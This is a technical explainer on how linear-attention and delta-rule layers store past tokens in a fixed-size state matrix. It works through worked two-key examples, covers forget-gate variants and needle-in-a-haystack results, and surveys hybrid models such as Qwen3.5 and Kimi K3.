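# Recurrent hidden states as associative memories in linear-attention and delta-rule models

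## How a layer comes to keep its past in one matrix

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Good predictions require some record of the earlier text. In a transformer, the design of most language models since 2017, this record is a list that gains an entry with every token. Linear attention is a family of layers that instead keep a single matrix of fixed size. Each token changes the matrix a little, and at later tokens the layer retrieves information about the past by multiplying the matrix by a vector.

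Researchers disagree about what such a matrix contains. The oldest answer, which supplied most of the field's vocabulary, is that the matrix is an associative memory, a store that returns one item when given another that was paired with it. The rival answers are easier to understand after seeing how the matrix arises from ordinary attention when one step is removed.

### Taking the softmax out of attention

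An attention layer receives token t as a vector xₜ and multiplies it by three trained matrices. The products are a key kₜ, a value vₜ and a query qₜ. The key acts as an address and the value as the content at that address. The query is the address from which the token itself wants to read. The layer appends every new key and value to a cache, and computes its output as a weighted average of all the values so far:

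yₜ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ vⱼ, with wₜⱼ = exp(kⱼ·qₜ) / Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ)

The sums run over all tokens up to t. The weights are computed with the softmax, which exponentiates the dot product of the query with each key and divides each result by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller vectors. Everything below concerns one head.

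The layer compares the thousandth token's query with a thousand keys, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, and the cache grows linearly.

Now remove the softmax and use the bare dot product kⱼ·qₜ as the weight. The output becomes

yₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼᵀ qₜ) = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qₜ

All that happened in the second step is that the brackets moved, which matrix multiplication allows. But the sum inside the brackets no longer contains the query. The layer can therefore compute it before any query arrives and carry it along. This sum is the state matrix, S. Each term v kᵀ is an outer product, a matrix with d_v rows and d_k columns (the lengths of the value and the key) whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. A new token adds one more outer product:

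Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, yₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The matrix S starts at zero. The layer adds each new key-value pair to S regardless of what S already holds, which is called an additive write. The layer can then discard the key and the value.

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, conclude from the equality that storing every past key and value has no benefit by itself. Without softmax, a transformer that stores them all produces the same outputs as a layer that stores only S. The growing cache helps only because softmax can pick a few entries sharply out of a large set.

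Practical versions transform the keys and queries as well as removing the softmax. The linear transformer that Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020 replaces exp(k·q) with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is a simple function with positive outputs, so the terms can still be regrouped as before. To keep the weights summing to 1, the layer also carries a vector z, the running sum of the φ(k), and divides each read by z·φ(q). Most later designs dropped the division. Irie and Gershman recommend passing keys and queries through a smooth activation function and then scaling them to unit length. From here on, k and q mean the vectors after any such treatment.

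### How much the matrix holds, and what it replaced

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by the newsletter writer codepointer, reports that S is 128 × 128 in each recurrent head of Kimi K3, a large current model. S therefore holds 16,384 numbers. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of length 128 would add 256 numbers to its cache per token, so the cache would be larger than S after 64 tokens. At a million tokens, the cache would hold 256 million numbers, while S would still hold 16,384.

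This gap is smaller in deployed models because their attention layers compress the cache. The attention layers of Kimi Linear, for instance, keep one vector of 576 numbers per token, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). The compressed cache still grows with each token, but by a smaller amount.

Many recurrent layers carry forward slightly more than S. They first pass their inputs through a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it, so they also have to store those few inputs. According to codepointer, a recurrent layer in Kimi K3 stores them in three small buffers, one each for queries, keys and values. Like S, these buffers have a fixed size.

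A state of fixed size was nothing new. The recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer had one too, but theirs was a vector s, with an update of the form

sₜ = σ(W_R sₜ₋₁ + W_I xₜ)

where σ is a squashing function and the two matrices W are trained. A vector state is expensive to enlarge. For s to hold 16,384 numbers, the matrix W_R would need 16,384² trained weights, roughly 268 million. The outer product gets a change to all 16,384 entries of S out of two vectors of 128 numbers each. According to Irie and Gershman, this ratio of trained parameters to changing variables was already part of the motivation for matrix states in 1993.

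The squashing function also forces training to process a text one token at a time, which uses a modern processor inefficiently. The update of S has no such function between steps, so training can split a text into chunks, process all the tokens in each chunk at once as attention without softmax, and pass S only from one chunk to the next. This gives the same outputs as updating S token by token.

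In the older networks, the state is a vector s that passes through fixed weights. In linear attention, the state S can itself be regarded as a set of weights that changes with every token, because the read S q is exactly what a one-layer neural network with weight matrix S computes from an input q. S is therefore called the fast weights, while the trained matrices that produce keys, values and queries are called the slow weights because they stay fixed after training.

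### Two pairs in one matrix

A case with two dimensions shows what additive writing does. Take two keys of unit length and two values:

- k₁ = (1, 0) with v₁ = (1, 0)
- k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with v₂ = (0, 1)

The first write puts v₁k₁ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] into the empty matrix. At this point a read with k₁ returns (1, 0), which is v₁ exactly. The second write adds v₂k₂ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], and the state is now

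S = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

Reading with k₁ gives (1, 0.6), where the right answer was (1, 0). Reading with k₂ gives (0.6, 1), where the right answer was (0, 1). The first error is 0.6 times v₂ and the second is 0.6 times v₁. The number is the same in both cases because it is the overlap of the two keys: k₁·k₂ = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. With any number of stored pairs and unit-length keys, the general form is

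S kᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ

Each read returns the right value plus a share of every other value, in proportion to how closely that value's key aligns with the key being read. This error is called interference. If k₂ had been (0, 1), at right angles to k₁, both reads would have been exact. A space of d_k dimensions has at most d_k directions at right angles to each other, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) concluded in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that retrieval must produce errors when a state holds more than d_k associations.

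Softmax attention would also get this example wrong. The query k₁ has dot products 1 and 0.6 with the two keys, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. The output is (0.60, 0.40), which contains proportionally more of the second value than the output from S. However, softmax attention can sharpen its weights if the query is longer. With a query ten times longer, the dot products become 10 and 6, the weights become about 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is nearly correct. The same longer query applied to S returns (10, 6), because the error grows by the same factor as the answer. A linear layer therefore can't become more precise this way and needs either keys that overlap less or a better rule for writing.

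The example's second weakness is that when a later token writes a new value under k₁, a read returns the sum of the old and new values (plus the interference). The best-known fix is the delta rule, which first reads what S returns for the key and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Most of the models named below use some form of it.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers were storing pairs in a matrix long before transformers existed. Karl Steinbuch's Lernmatrix, or learning matrix, of 1961 was a grid in which one set of lines stood for the features of a pattern and the crossing lines stood for its meanings. Training strengthened the connections between lines that were active together, so that a set of features later activated the matching meaning. Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory of 1972 has the form derived above, in which writing adds an outer product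 and reading multiplies the matrix by a vector.

In these early memories, a person chose the patterns and a fixed rule associated them. Schlag and colleagues distinguish them from later systems that learn what to associate. In the 1980s Christoph von der Malsburg, and later Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, proposed networks with both slow and fast-changing weights, but these networks also had no way to learn how the fast weights should change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weight controllers of 1991 and 1992 could learn this. In them, a slow network learns by gradient descent to produce two vectors at each step, and their outer product changes the weights of a second, fast network.

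Researchers studying attention later arrived at the same algebra. Jimmy Ba and colleagues connected a variant of fast weights with attention in 2016, and Katharopoulos and colleagues derived the recurrent form of linear attention in 2020. A year later, Schlag and colleagues showed that linear transformers and the fast weight systems of the early 1990s are formally equivalent, apart from normalisation. The equivalence requires small adjustments, because the 1990s version could apply an activation function to the whole matrix after each write, and it read the matrix using the input itself instead of a separate query.

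The equivalence is between formulas, so whether a trained model uses the formula as a memory has to be tested empirically. Kohonen knew which pairs had been stored in the matrix, but in a trained language model gradient descent determines the keys and values, and nobody specified that they should serve as addresses and contents.

### Which models have such layers

Irie and Gershman note that the plain additive layer performed well below softmax attention. The large models of 2025 and 2026 use improved versions, which three Chinese developers have built into their main model lines, almost always together with some softmax attention.

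Alibaba's Qwen models use Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a forget gate, a number that shrinks the old state at each token. *FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper on running these layers faster, lists it in the company's hybrid models from Qwen3-Next to the Qwen3.8 series. The largest Qwen3.5 has 60 layers in 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, according to Qwen's model card. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 64 value heads of dimension 128, with one state per head, so its states hold about a million numbers in total, whatever the length of the text.

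Moonshot AI tried its own variant, Kimi Delta Attention, in Kimi Linear, a fairly small model of October 2025 with the same ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer. The blogger jianyuh (2025) reports in notes on the Kimi Linear paper that this ratio gave a better trade-off between speed and prediction error than 1:1 or 7:1. Moonshot then scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as a model built on Kimi Delta Attention. Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 such layers out of 93. K3's successor of November 2026, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69. Moonshot changed the other 24, which now attend to at most 2,048 selected tokens per query instead of the whole text.

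There is less evidence about the GLM models of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). According to the company's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, that model is its first to combine linear attention with sparse attention, which looks only at selected tokens, and its cache is 4.4 times smaller than GLM-5.3's. The page lists 45 layers, and Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, counts 34 of them as Kimi Delta Attention. Z.ai also wrote that it was scaling the recipe to larger models, but it is unknown whether GLM-5.4 follows it. The company had not yet published that model's architecture when it appeared on 23 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

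| Model | Layers | Recurrent layers | Remaining layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 60 | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 full attention |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 full attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45 | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 sparse attention |

The case for these hybrids is strongest for long texts and many simultaneous users. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes trying the Qwen3-Next recipe for Mellum 2, a model that completes code inside an editor. With short inputs and one request at a time, every hybrid benchmarked was substantially slower than plain attention. The report attributes this to immature software, and the team plans to try again.

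### The question

About three quarters of the layers in these models thus carry their past in matrices like S, but developers and researchers describe the role of those matrices differently. Z.ai assigns local dependencies to linear attention and the retrieval of distant context to sparse attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues from its experiments that linear attention helps construct the query and softmax attention then performs the lookup. If that is right, some of what S contains is more an intermediate result for building the query than a record of the text.

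In the toy example, the state S = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] came from writing the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8). Writing (1, 0.6) under (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) under (0, 1) produces the same matrix. Someone who knows the two keys can solve for the two values exactly, but someone who has only S cannot tell which pairs were written, or whether "pairs" is the right description at all.

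## The view that the state is a key-value memory

Researchers who regard S as a memory base their case on what a layer does with S. Their case does not require recovering the written pairs from S alone, which nobody can do. Irie and Gershman describe a memory as a storage with operations that write to it and read from it. S fits that description, as did Kohonen's 1972 matrix. Both differ from the associative memories best known in neuroscience, such as Hopfield networks, which restore a pattern from a damaged copy of it. S can pair a key with any value, as long as reads separate the keys well enough.

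Schlag and colleagues describe the trained matrices as a slow network that programs the fast one, S. The slow network's output for a token amounts to an instruction to store a particular value at a particular address. The slow network is not trained on examples of good instructions, only to reduce errors in predicting the next token. If a prediction at token 500 would have been better had a read returned a value from token 20, gradient descent changes the trained matrices to adjust both the write at token 20 and the read at token 500, so that the read returns more of that value. The slow network can therefore learn to store values that improve later predictions.

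In a story where Anna lives in Paris and moves to Rome 300 tokens later, a head might, on this view, write a vector for Paris under a key for Anna's home and later write a vector for Rome under the same key. (Keys in trained models need not correspond to anything so tidy.) A softmax cache keeps both entries unchanged until they are evicted. An additive state returns the sum of the two city vectors. Schlag and colleagues consider the ability to update earlier knowledge critical for many problems, and argue that when a memory has more pairs than room, the model should select which ones to keep. Additive writing allows neither, because what it adds to S doesn't depend on what S already holds.

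### Deriving the delta rule

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the delta rule in 1960 as a way of training simple networks. Schlag and colleagues put it inside the layer, where it runs once per token. The layer first reads the value that S currently returns for the new key:

v_old = S k

It then mixes this with the token's own value, using a write strength β between 0 and 1:

v_new = β v + (1 − β) v_old

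Finally it takes the old value out from under the key and puts the mixture in:

S ← S − v_old kᵀ + v_new kᵀ

The two added terms share the factor kᵀ, and the difference v_new − v_old equals β(v − v_old). So the update shortens to

S ← S + β(v − S k)kᵀ

This is the delta rule in its usual form. The layer writes an outer product, as before, but the vector that it writes is the gap between the wanted value and the value already there. (The same formula is one step of gradient descent on the squared gap, which is the starting point of a rival view.)

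Multiplying out the bracket gives a second form:

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The first term erases and the second writes. *KDA+* (2026), a paper about keeping such states numerically stable, uses the expanded form for exactly this separation.

When k has unit length, the matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies k by 1 − β and leaves any vector orthogonal to k unchanged. So with 128-dimensional keys, a write weakens what S holds in the direction of k and doesn't affect the 127 directions orthogonal to it.

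After the update, a read with k returns (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new one. If β = 0, S doesn't change, which suits a token with nothing worth storing. If β = 1, the new value replaces the old one. At β = 0.5, one write leaves half of the old value, and three writes of the same new value leave an eighth of it. The layer computes β from the token's vector xₜ with a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Schlag and colleagues point out that above the first layer, xₜ carries information about the earlier text, so the write strength can depend on context as well as on the current token.

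All of this requires keys of unit length, because the squared length of k multiplies the correction. The 2021 version scaled keys differently, making their components positive with a sum of 1. A key such as (0.5, 0.5) then has a squared length of 0.5, and a write at β = 1 covers only half the distance to the new value. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, switched to unit length partly because full strength then means full erasure. It also worked better. In a model with 340 million parameters, this change alone lowered perplexity from 31.1 to 28.0. (Perplexity measures prediction error as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally unsure, so lower is better.)

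One later modification is harder to reconcile with the memory view. Irie and Gershman let β go up to 2 so that a layer can track things that alternate, such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. At β = 2, a read with k returns 2v minus the old value. It is hard to call that storing v, and the old value remains with its sign reversed.

### The two pairs again

The example with two pairs, with β = 1 throughout, shows both a benefit and a drawback of the correction. The keys were k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.6, and their values were v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1).

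The first write goes into an empty matrix, so there is nothing to correct and S becomes [[1, 0], [0, 0]], as under the additive rule. Before the second write, the layer reads S with k₂ and gets (0.6, 0), although nothing has yet used k₂ as a key. This is the first pair showing through the overlap. The gap between v₂ and this read is (−0.6, 1), and the layer adds its outer product with k₂:

(−0.6, 1) k₂ᵀ = [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]

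S = [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]

Reading with k₂ now gives the correct value, (0, 1), whereas the additive state gave (0.6, 1). Reading with k₁ gives (0.64, 0.6), whereas the additive state gave (1, 0.6) and the correct value is (1, 0). The newer pair is therefore recalled more accurately than under the additive rule, and the older pair less accurately.

In the expanded form of the delta rule, erasing along k₂ removes 0.36 of v₁, the square of the 0.6 overlap between the keys, and writing v₂ adds 0.6 of v₂ to every read with k₁. The additive rule causes only the second error. The delta rule keeps the newest item accurate but distorts the older one, more so as the overlap grows.

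A 2 × 2 state can store both pairs exactly even though their keys overlap, since the matrix [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]] returns both values. The delta rule doesn't reach that matrix in one pass because each write corrects only the value returned for the current key. If the text kept repeating the two pairs in turn, each further write would reduce the remaining error to 0.6 times its previous size, and S would approach the exact solution.

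### A new value under an old key

A third token now writes the value (0, 2) under k₁, as in the sentence where Anna moves. The additive rule adds (0, 2)k₁ᵀ to its state. A read with k₁ then returns (1, 2.6), the sum of the old value (1, 0), the new value (0, 2) and the interference (0, 0.6) from the second pair. The delta rule first reads (0.64, 0.6) under k₁, then writes the difference between the new value and that reading, (−0.64, 1.4). Its state becomes [[0, −0.48], [2, 0.8]], and a read with k₁ returns (0, 2).

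| Read | Right answer | Additive rule | Delta rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ after two writes | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
| k₂ after two writes | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| k₁ after the third write | (0, 2) | (1, 2.6) | (0, 2) |
| k₂ after the third write | (0, 1) | (0.6, 2.2) | (−0.38, 1.84) |

The correction removes the interference along with the old value, because the layer reads the two as one vector and cannot separate them. The key k₂, which returned its exact value before the third write, now returns a poor one because it has become the older item. If the keys had been orthogonal, the third write would not have changed what k₂ returns under either rule.

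Irie and Gershman give the example of a text that presents the same key-value pair twice. Under the additive rule, the second write makes the state return 2v for the key instead of v, even though the stored association was already correct. Under the delta rule, the gap between the retrieved value and v is zero the second time, so S doesn't change.

### The 2021 experiments

Schlag and colleagues tested the argument on two artificial tasks that require little besides memory. The model receives a sequence of randomly chosen key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must return that key's value. Because the query comes last, it can't influence which pairs the model stores. Each value is a vector with a single 1 in it, so different values never overlap. Training determines the key vectors.

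In the first task, every key occurred once, and the number of pairs rose from 20 to 600 in steps of 20. Each key had 64 numbers, and all the linear-attention models wrote additively. Plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Schlag and colleagues also tried functions φ that stretch each key to 128, 256 or 384 numbers and set many of them to zero, which makes it easier for keys to be at right angles. Those models began to fail as the number of pairs neared 128, 256 and 384 respectively, so the point of failure rose with the length of the keys. A method that imitates the softmax with random features never reached zero error. Softmax attention did best but had some difficulty above 500 pairs.

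The second task compared rules for writing to the memory. Each sequence had 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys and 20 values with repetition, so keys recurred with new values, and the correct answer was the most recent value. The additive rule failed even though the stretched keys had 128 numbers, more than enough for 20 associations. The delta rule reached a lower error than the additive rule and two versions of an earlier update rule from the same group, and its error remained the lowest with up to 200 keys.

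Both tasks reward retrieval directly, since training minimises the distance between what the model reads and what it should have stored. They show that gradient descent can turn these formulas into a working memory when the task requires one. It is harder to judge from the same paper whether this also happens when the task is to predict text. On WikiText-103, a collection of long Wikipedia articles, the delta rule lowered the perplexity of a model with 40 million parameters from 38.3 to 35.5, against 34.1 for a transformer. When Schlag and colleagues trained a larger model to carry S forward without clearing it, the additive version's perplexity exceeded 260, compared with 29.4 for the delta version.

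These gains are consistent with the memory view, but they don't rule out other explanations. Longer keys, which increase capacity, did not improve the additive models' predictions, and Schlag and colleagues suggested that language modelling might not need exact retrieval. The additive version's collapse over long texts could simply result from its state growing as outer products accumulate, whereas a delta-rule write removes something from the state before adding to it.

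### Training the rule in parallel

What the delta rule writes for each token depends on the state left by the previous one, so the first implementation processed each text one token at a time. *DeltaNet Explained (Part II)*, a blog post by Songlin Yang, links this to the difficulty of scaling up DeltaNet, the usual name for a layer with this rule. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by using the fact that S is still a sum of outer products, Σᵢ uᵢkᵢᵀ, where uᵢ is the correction that token i wrote. Each correction depends on the earlier ones only through dot products between keys: uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Σᵢ uᵢ(kᵢ·kₜ)), where the sum runs over the tokens before t. In the example with two pairs, this gives u₂ = v₂ − 0.6v₁ = (−0.6, 1) without using S. For a chunk of typically 64 or 128 tokens, these formulas form a triangular system of linear equations, which a graphics processor can solve largely by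 matrix multiplication, the operation it does fastest. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so a layer that leaves the processor mostly idle is impractical even if its recall is excellent. With the new algorithm, DeltaNet trained almost as fast as gated linear attention, a rival layer that writes additively and has a forget gate, and developers could consider it for models of any size.

Yang and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 16.87, against 16.85 for a transformer and 17.22 for gated linear attention. The recurrent layers in the Qwen and Kimi models are derived from this model's, with forget gates added. Even the smallest Qwen3.5, which has 0.8 billion parameters, uses them for 18 of its 24 layers, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026).

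The larger experiments also gave better evidence for the memory view than perplexity does. In MQAR, a test in which a model reads many key-value pairs and must then recall several of the values, DeltaNet answered perfectly in the hardest setting, without the short convolution that other recurrent models use. Yang and colleagues also compared it with gated linear attention on real documents. At 340 million parameters, with short convolutions and states of the same size in both models, DeltaNet scored 26.4% against 24.0% at extracting facts from web pages and 12.8% against 7.3% at extracting them from PDF files. At 1.3 billion parameters the order reversed, and DeltaNet scored 49.5% against 52.4% on the web pages and 17.2% against 22.3% on the PDF files. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to gated linear attention's state, which was twice as large as DeltaNet's at that scale. If they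 are right, the reversal also supports the memory view, because a larger memory should return more facts.

The transformer did far better than either on the web pages, with 66.6%. Irie and Gershman accept this weakness. They rate the retrieval precision of fast weights as low and that of softmax attention as high, and they regard hybrid models as a sensible division of labour between the two. Supporters of the memory view therefore claim only that S stores associations, some of which are retrieved imprecisely.

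### What should be true of a trained model

*One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) states the view for additive layers, in which a query retrieves a mixture of the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. If trained models use S this way, and use the delta rule to revise it, four things should follow.

1. Errors grow with key overlap. Under the delta rule, writing v under k changes the read at another key k′ by β(v − S k)(k·k′). According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), key overlap alone controls interference under both the additive and the delta rule. Values whose keys have many close neighbours should therefore come back most distorted, and a write at right angles to a stored key should do it no harm.

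2. A repeated key replaces its value. The algebra guarantees this only when the second token produces the same key as the first and a write strength close to 1. Training guarantees neither. Anna's second appearance comes in a different sentence from her first, so the two keys may differ, and the layer may have settled on weak writes that leave most of the old value in place.

3. Queries resemble the keys they seek. A layer computes queries and keys with separate trained matrices, and nothing in the formulas forces the results to point the same way. But the delta rule makes S return the right value at k, and a query in some other direction gets no such assurance. A token that needs Anna's address should produce a query close to the key under which an earlier token stored it.

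4. Anyone holding a key can read its value. A researcher who records the keys while a model processes a text should be able to multiply S by one of them and get back something close to the value that went in, at least until later writes disturb it. The model's own queries aren't needed for this. The researcher does have to read from the whole state, because the individual outer products in it contain corrections. In the two-pair example, the vector written under k₂ was (−0.6, 1), and only the complete S returns (0, 1).

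## How forget gates and separate erase directions change the memory

A delta-rule write changes what the state S returns only along the direction of its key. This is a drawback when a text changes subject and most of what S holds becomes useless. With 128-dimensional keys, S can hold content in 128 independent directions, and each write clears at most one of them, so a layer needs at least 128 tokens to empty a full state. A forget gate can nearly empty it in one token by multiplying all of S by a number close to 0. Since 2024, developers have combined gates with the delta rule in several ways, and some of the resulting layers erase along a different direction from the one they write along.

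Nearly all of these layers multiply the old state by a matrix and then add an outer product:

S ← S A + (new outer product)

The transition matrix A determines what happens to the associations already in S. It is the identity I in plain linear attention and I − βkkᵀ in DeltaNet. A forget gate introduces either a single number α for the whole head or a diagonal matrix D, which has a separate gate for each channel (component) of the keys. The symbol ⊙ denotes component-by-component multiplication of two vectors. The text explains each of the other new symbols with the layer that uses it.

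| Layer | Update | What fades | Where it erases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S ← S + v kᵀ | nothing | nowhere |
| RWKV-4 | s ← d ⊙ s + exp(k) ⊙ v | each channel, at a fixed rate | nowhere |
| RWKV-5 | S ← S D + v kᵀ (D fixed) | each key channel, at a fixed rate | nowhere |
| RWKV-6, gated linear attention | S ← S D + v kᵀ | each key channel | nowhere |
| Mamba-2 | S ← α S + v kᵀ | the whole state | nowhere |
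| DeltaNet | S ← S(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ | nothing | at k |
| Gated DeltaNet | S ← α S(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ | the whole state | at k |
| RWKV-7 | S ← S(D − κ(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ) + v k′ᵀ | each key channel | at κ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S ← S D(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ | each key channel | at k |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S ← S D(I − (b ⊙ k)kᵀ) + (w ⊙ v)kᵀ | each key channel | reads at b ⊙ k, subtracts along k |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention | S ← S D(I − γ e eᵀ)(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ | each key channel | at e, then at k |

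### Fading the whole state

Mamba-2 (Dao and Gu, 2024) uses the simplest gate that depends on the input. Each head computes one number α between 0 and 1 from the current token, multiplies the old state by it, and adds the new association. By token 500, an association written at token 20 has been multiplied by the 480 gates from tokens 21 to 500. If every gate is 0.99, an association that no later write changes halves in about 69 tokens, and only 0.00004 of it remains after 1,000. To keep half of it for 4,000 tokens, the gates would have to average about 0.9998.

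Most of these layers rescale each read to a standard size before using it, so shrinking S has no effect by itself. If a layer wrote nothing for 1,000 tokens, a read would still return the old value at full strength. Fading matters because newer writes enter at full size and outweigh the older ones.

A gate also limits how large the state can grow. With every gate at 0.99, the weights of all past writes add up to at most 100, however long the text. A purely additive model lacks this limit, and its predictions collapsed when Schlag and colleagues carried S forward over long texts. In *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a gated model on texts of 2,000 tokens, and its predictions did not get much worse on texts of more than 20,000.

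The earlier example with two pairs shows how fading differs from erasing. The state held v₁ = (1, 0) under k₁ = (1, 0) when the layer wrote v₂ = (0, 1) under k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that a gate of 0.5 halves the state before an additive second write. The result is

S = [[0.5, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

A read with k₂ returns (0.3, 1), compared with (0.6, 1) under the additive rule without a gate, so the gate halves the interference from the first pair. But it also halves the first value, since a read with k₁ now returns (0.5, 0.6). The delta rule did better on both counts, since a read with k₂ returned exactly (0, 1) and a read with k₁ kept 0.64 of the first value. A gate could remove all of the interference only by removing all of the first pair. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, call decay "a blunt tool" for this reason.

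One advantage of fading over the delta rule is that it weakens even associations whose keys are orthogonal to every later key. Under the delta rule alone, these associations stay in S unchanged, whether or not they are still useful.

### A separate gate for each channel

RWKV is an open-source series of recurrent language models whose state began without addresses and gained them in later versions. *Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) introduces versions 5 and 6 and restates the formula of version 4. The state of RWKV-4 consists of two vectors. One sums the past values, weighting each channel by the exponential of the key and fading it at a fixed rate d. The other sums the weights with the same fading. Dividing the first by the second gives a weighted average of past values, with some extra weight for the current token.

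RWKV-4 computes this average without a query. The key determines how much of a value enters the state, and two tokens that require different facts would receive the same average. The layer can only rescale the average's channels afterwards. This makes the state hard to describe as an associative memory. Yang and colleagues found that RWKV-4 did worse than models with matrix states on the MQAR recall test.

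RWKV-5 replaced the vectors with a matrix S for each head, which the layer reads with a query. Its gates, one per key channel, are still learned constants. In RWKV-6 and gated linear attention, which separate groups developed at about the same time, the gates depend on the current token, so a layer can keep its state through one passage and let it fade in the next. When reading, RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 also add the current token's contribution with its own trained weight, so their output doesn't come only from the stored state.

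Token-dependent gates seem to help. Yang and colleagues compared gated linear attention with RetNet, which fades each head's whole state at a fixed rate. At 1.3 billion parameters, gated linear attention had a perplexity of 17.22 and extracted 50.6% of the requested facts from web pages, while RetNet had a perplexity of 18.64 and extracted 42.8%. Gated linear attention also has a separate gate for each channel, whereas RetNet has one decay rate per head, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

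Training doesn't automatically produce long memories, so gated linear attention favours slow forgetting by setting each gate to the sixteenth root of a sigmoid's output. Without the root, a sigmoid output of 0.5 would halve a channel at every token. With the root, halving takes 16 tokens, and an output of 0.9 gives a half-life of about 105 tokens.

Separate gates also change the direction of stored keys, because multiplying an outer product v kᵀ by D leaves v alone and shrinks the components of k by different amounts. For example, if v₂ is stored under k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the second channel halves while the first doesn't fade, the state holds v₂ under (0.6, 0.4). A read with the original k₂ returns 0.68v₂, while a read with k₁ = (1, 0) still returns 0.6v₂. Once the second channel has faded completely, a read with k₂ returns only 0.36v₂, which is less than the 0.6v₂ that interferes with reads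 using k₁.

Per-channel gates can therefore increase interference as well as reduce it. They work best if the slow network stores lasting information under keys that use the channels that decay slowly. Reading S later with a recorded key also requires accounting for how the gates have changed the copy of that key stored in S.

Mamba-2 has only one gate per head because of hardware constraints. According to Yang and colleagues, the original Mamba's more flexible gate prevented the use of fast matrix multiplication, which kept the state small. Using a single gate value per head made larger states practical. Gated linear attention is a compromise between these two designs. Adding separate gates for its value channels improved results only marginally.

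### Gated DeltaNet and the needle tests

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combines Mamba-2's gate and the delta rule in one update. The layer multiplies the state S by the gate α, reads the decayed state with the key k, and then writes the difference between the value v and that read, scaled by β. This is the ordinary delta rule when α is near 1, but when α is near 0 the layer clears the earlier memory and keeps only the current key-value pair.

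The three designs were compared on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a key-value pair in a long text and then prompt the model for the value. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. In the easiest version, the surrounding text is one repeated artificial passage. In the others, it is real essays, and the value is either a number or a UUID, a long random identifier. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

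| Surrounding text and value | Length | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passage | 1K | 97.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Repeated passage | 4K | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| Repeated passage | 8K | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Essays, number | 4K | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Essays, UUID | 1K | 85.2 | 64.4 | 86.6 |
| Essays, UUID | 2K | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Essays, UUID | 4K | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

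The repeated passage contains almost nothing else worth storing, so this version mainly tests whether a layer can keep one item for a long time. DeltaNet, which has no gate, keeps the item almost perfectly. Mamba-2 loses it, and Yang and colleagues conclude that decay harms retention. Mamba-2's formula allows gates close enough to 1 to avoid this loss, but training on ordinary text apparently set them lower than this unusual test requires.

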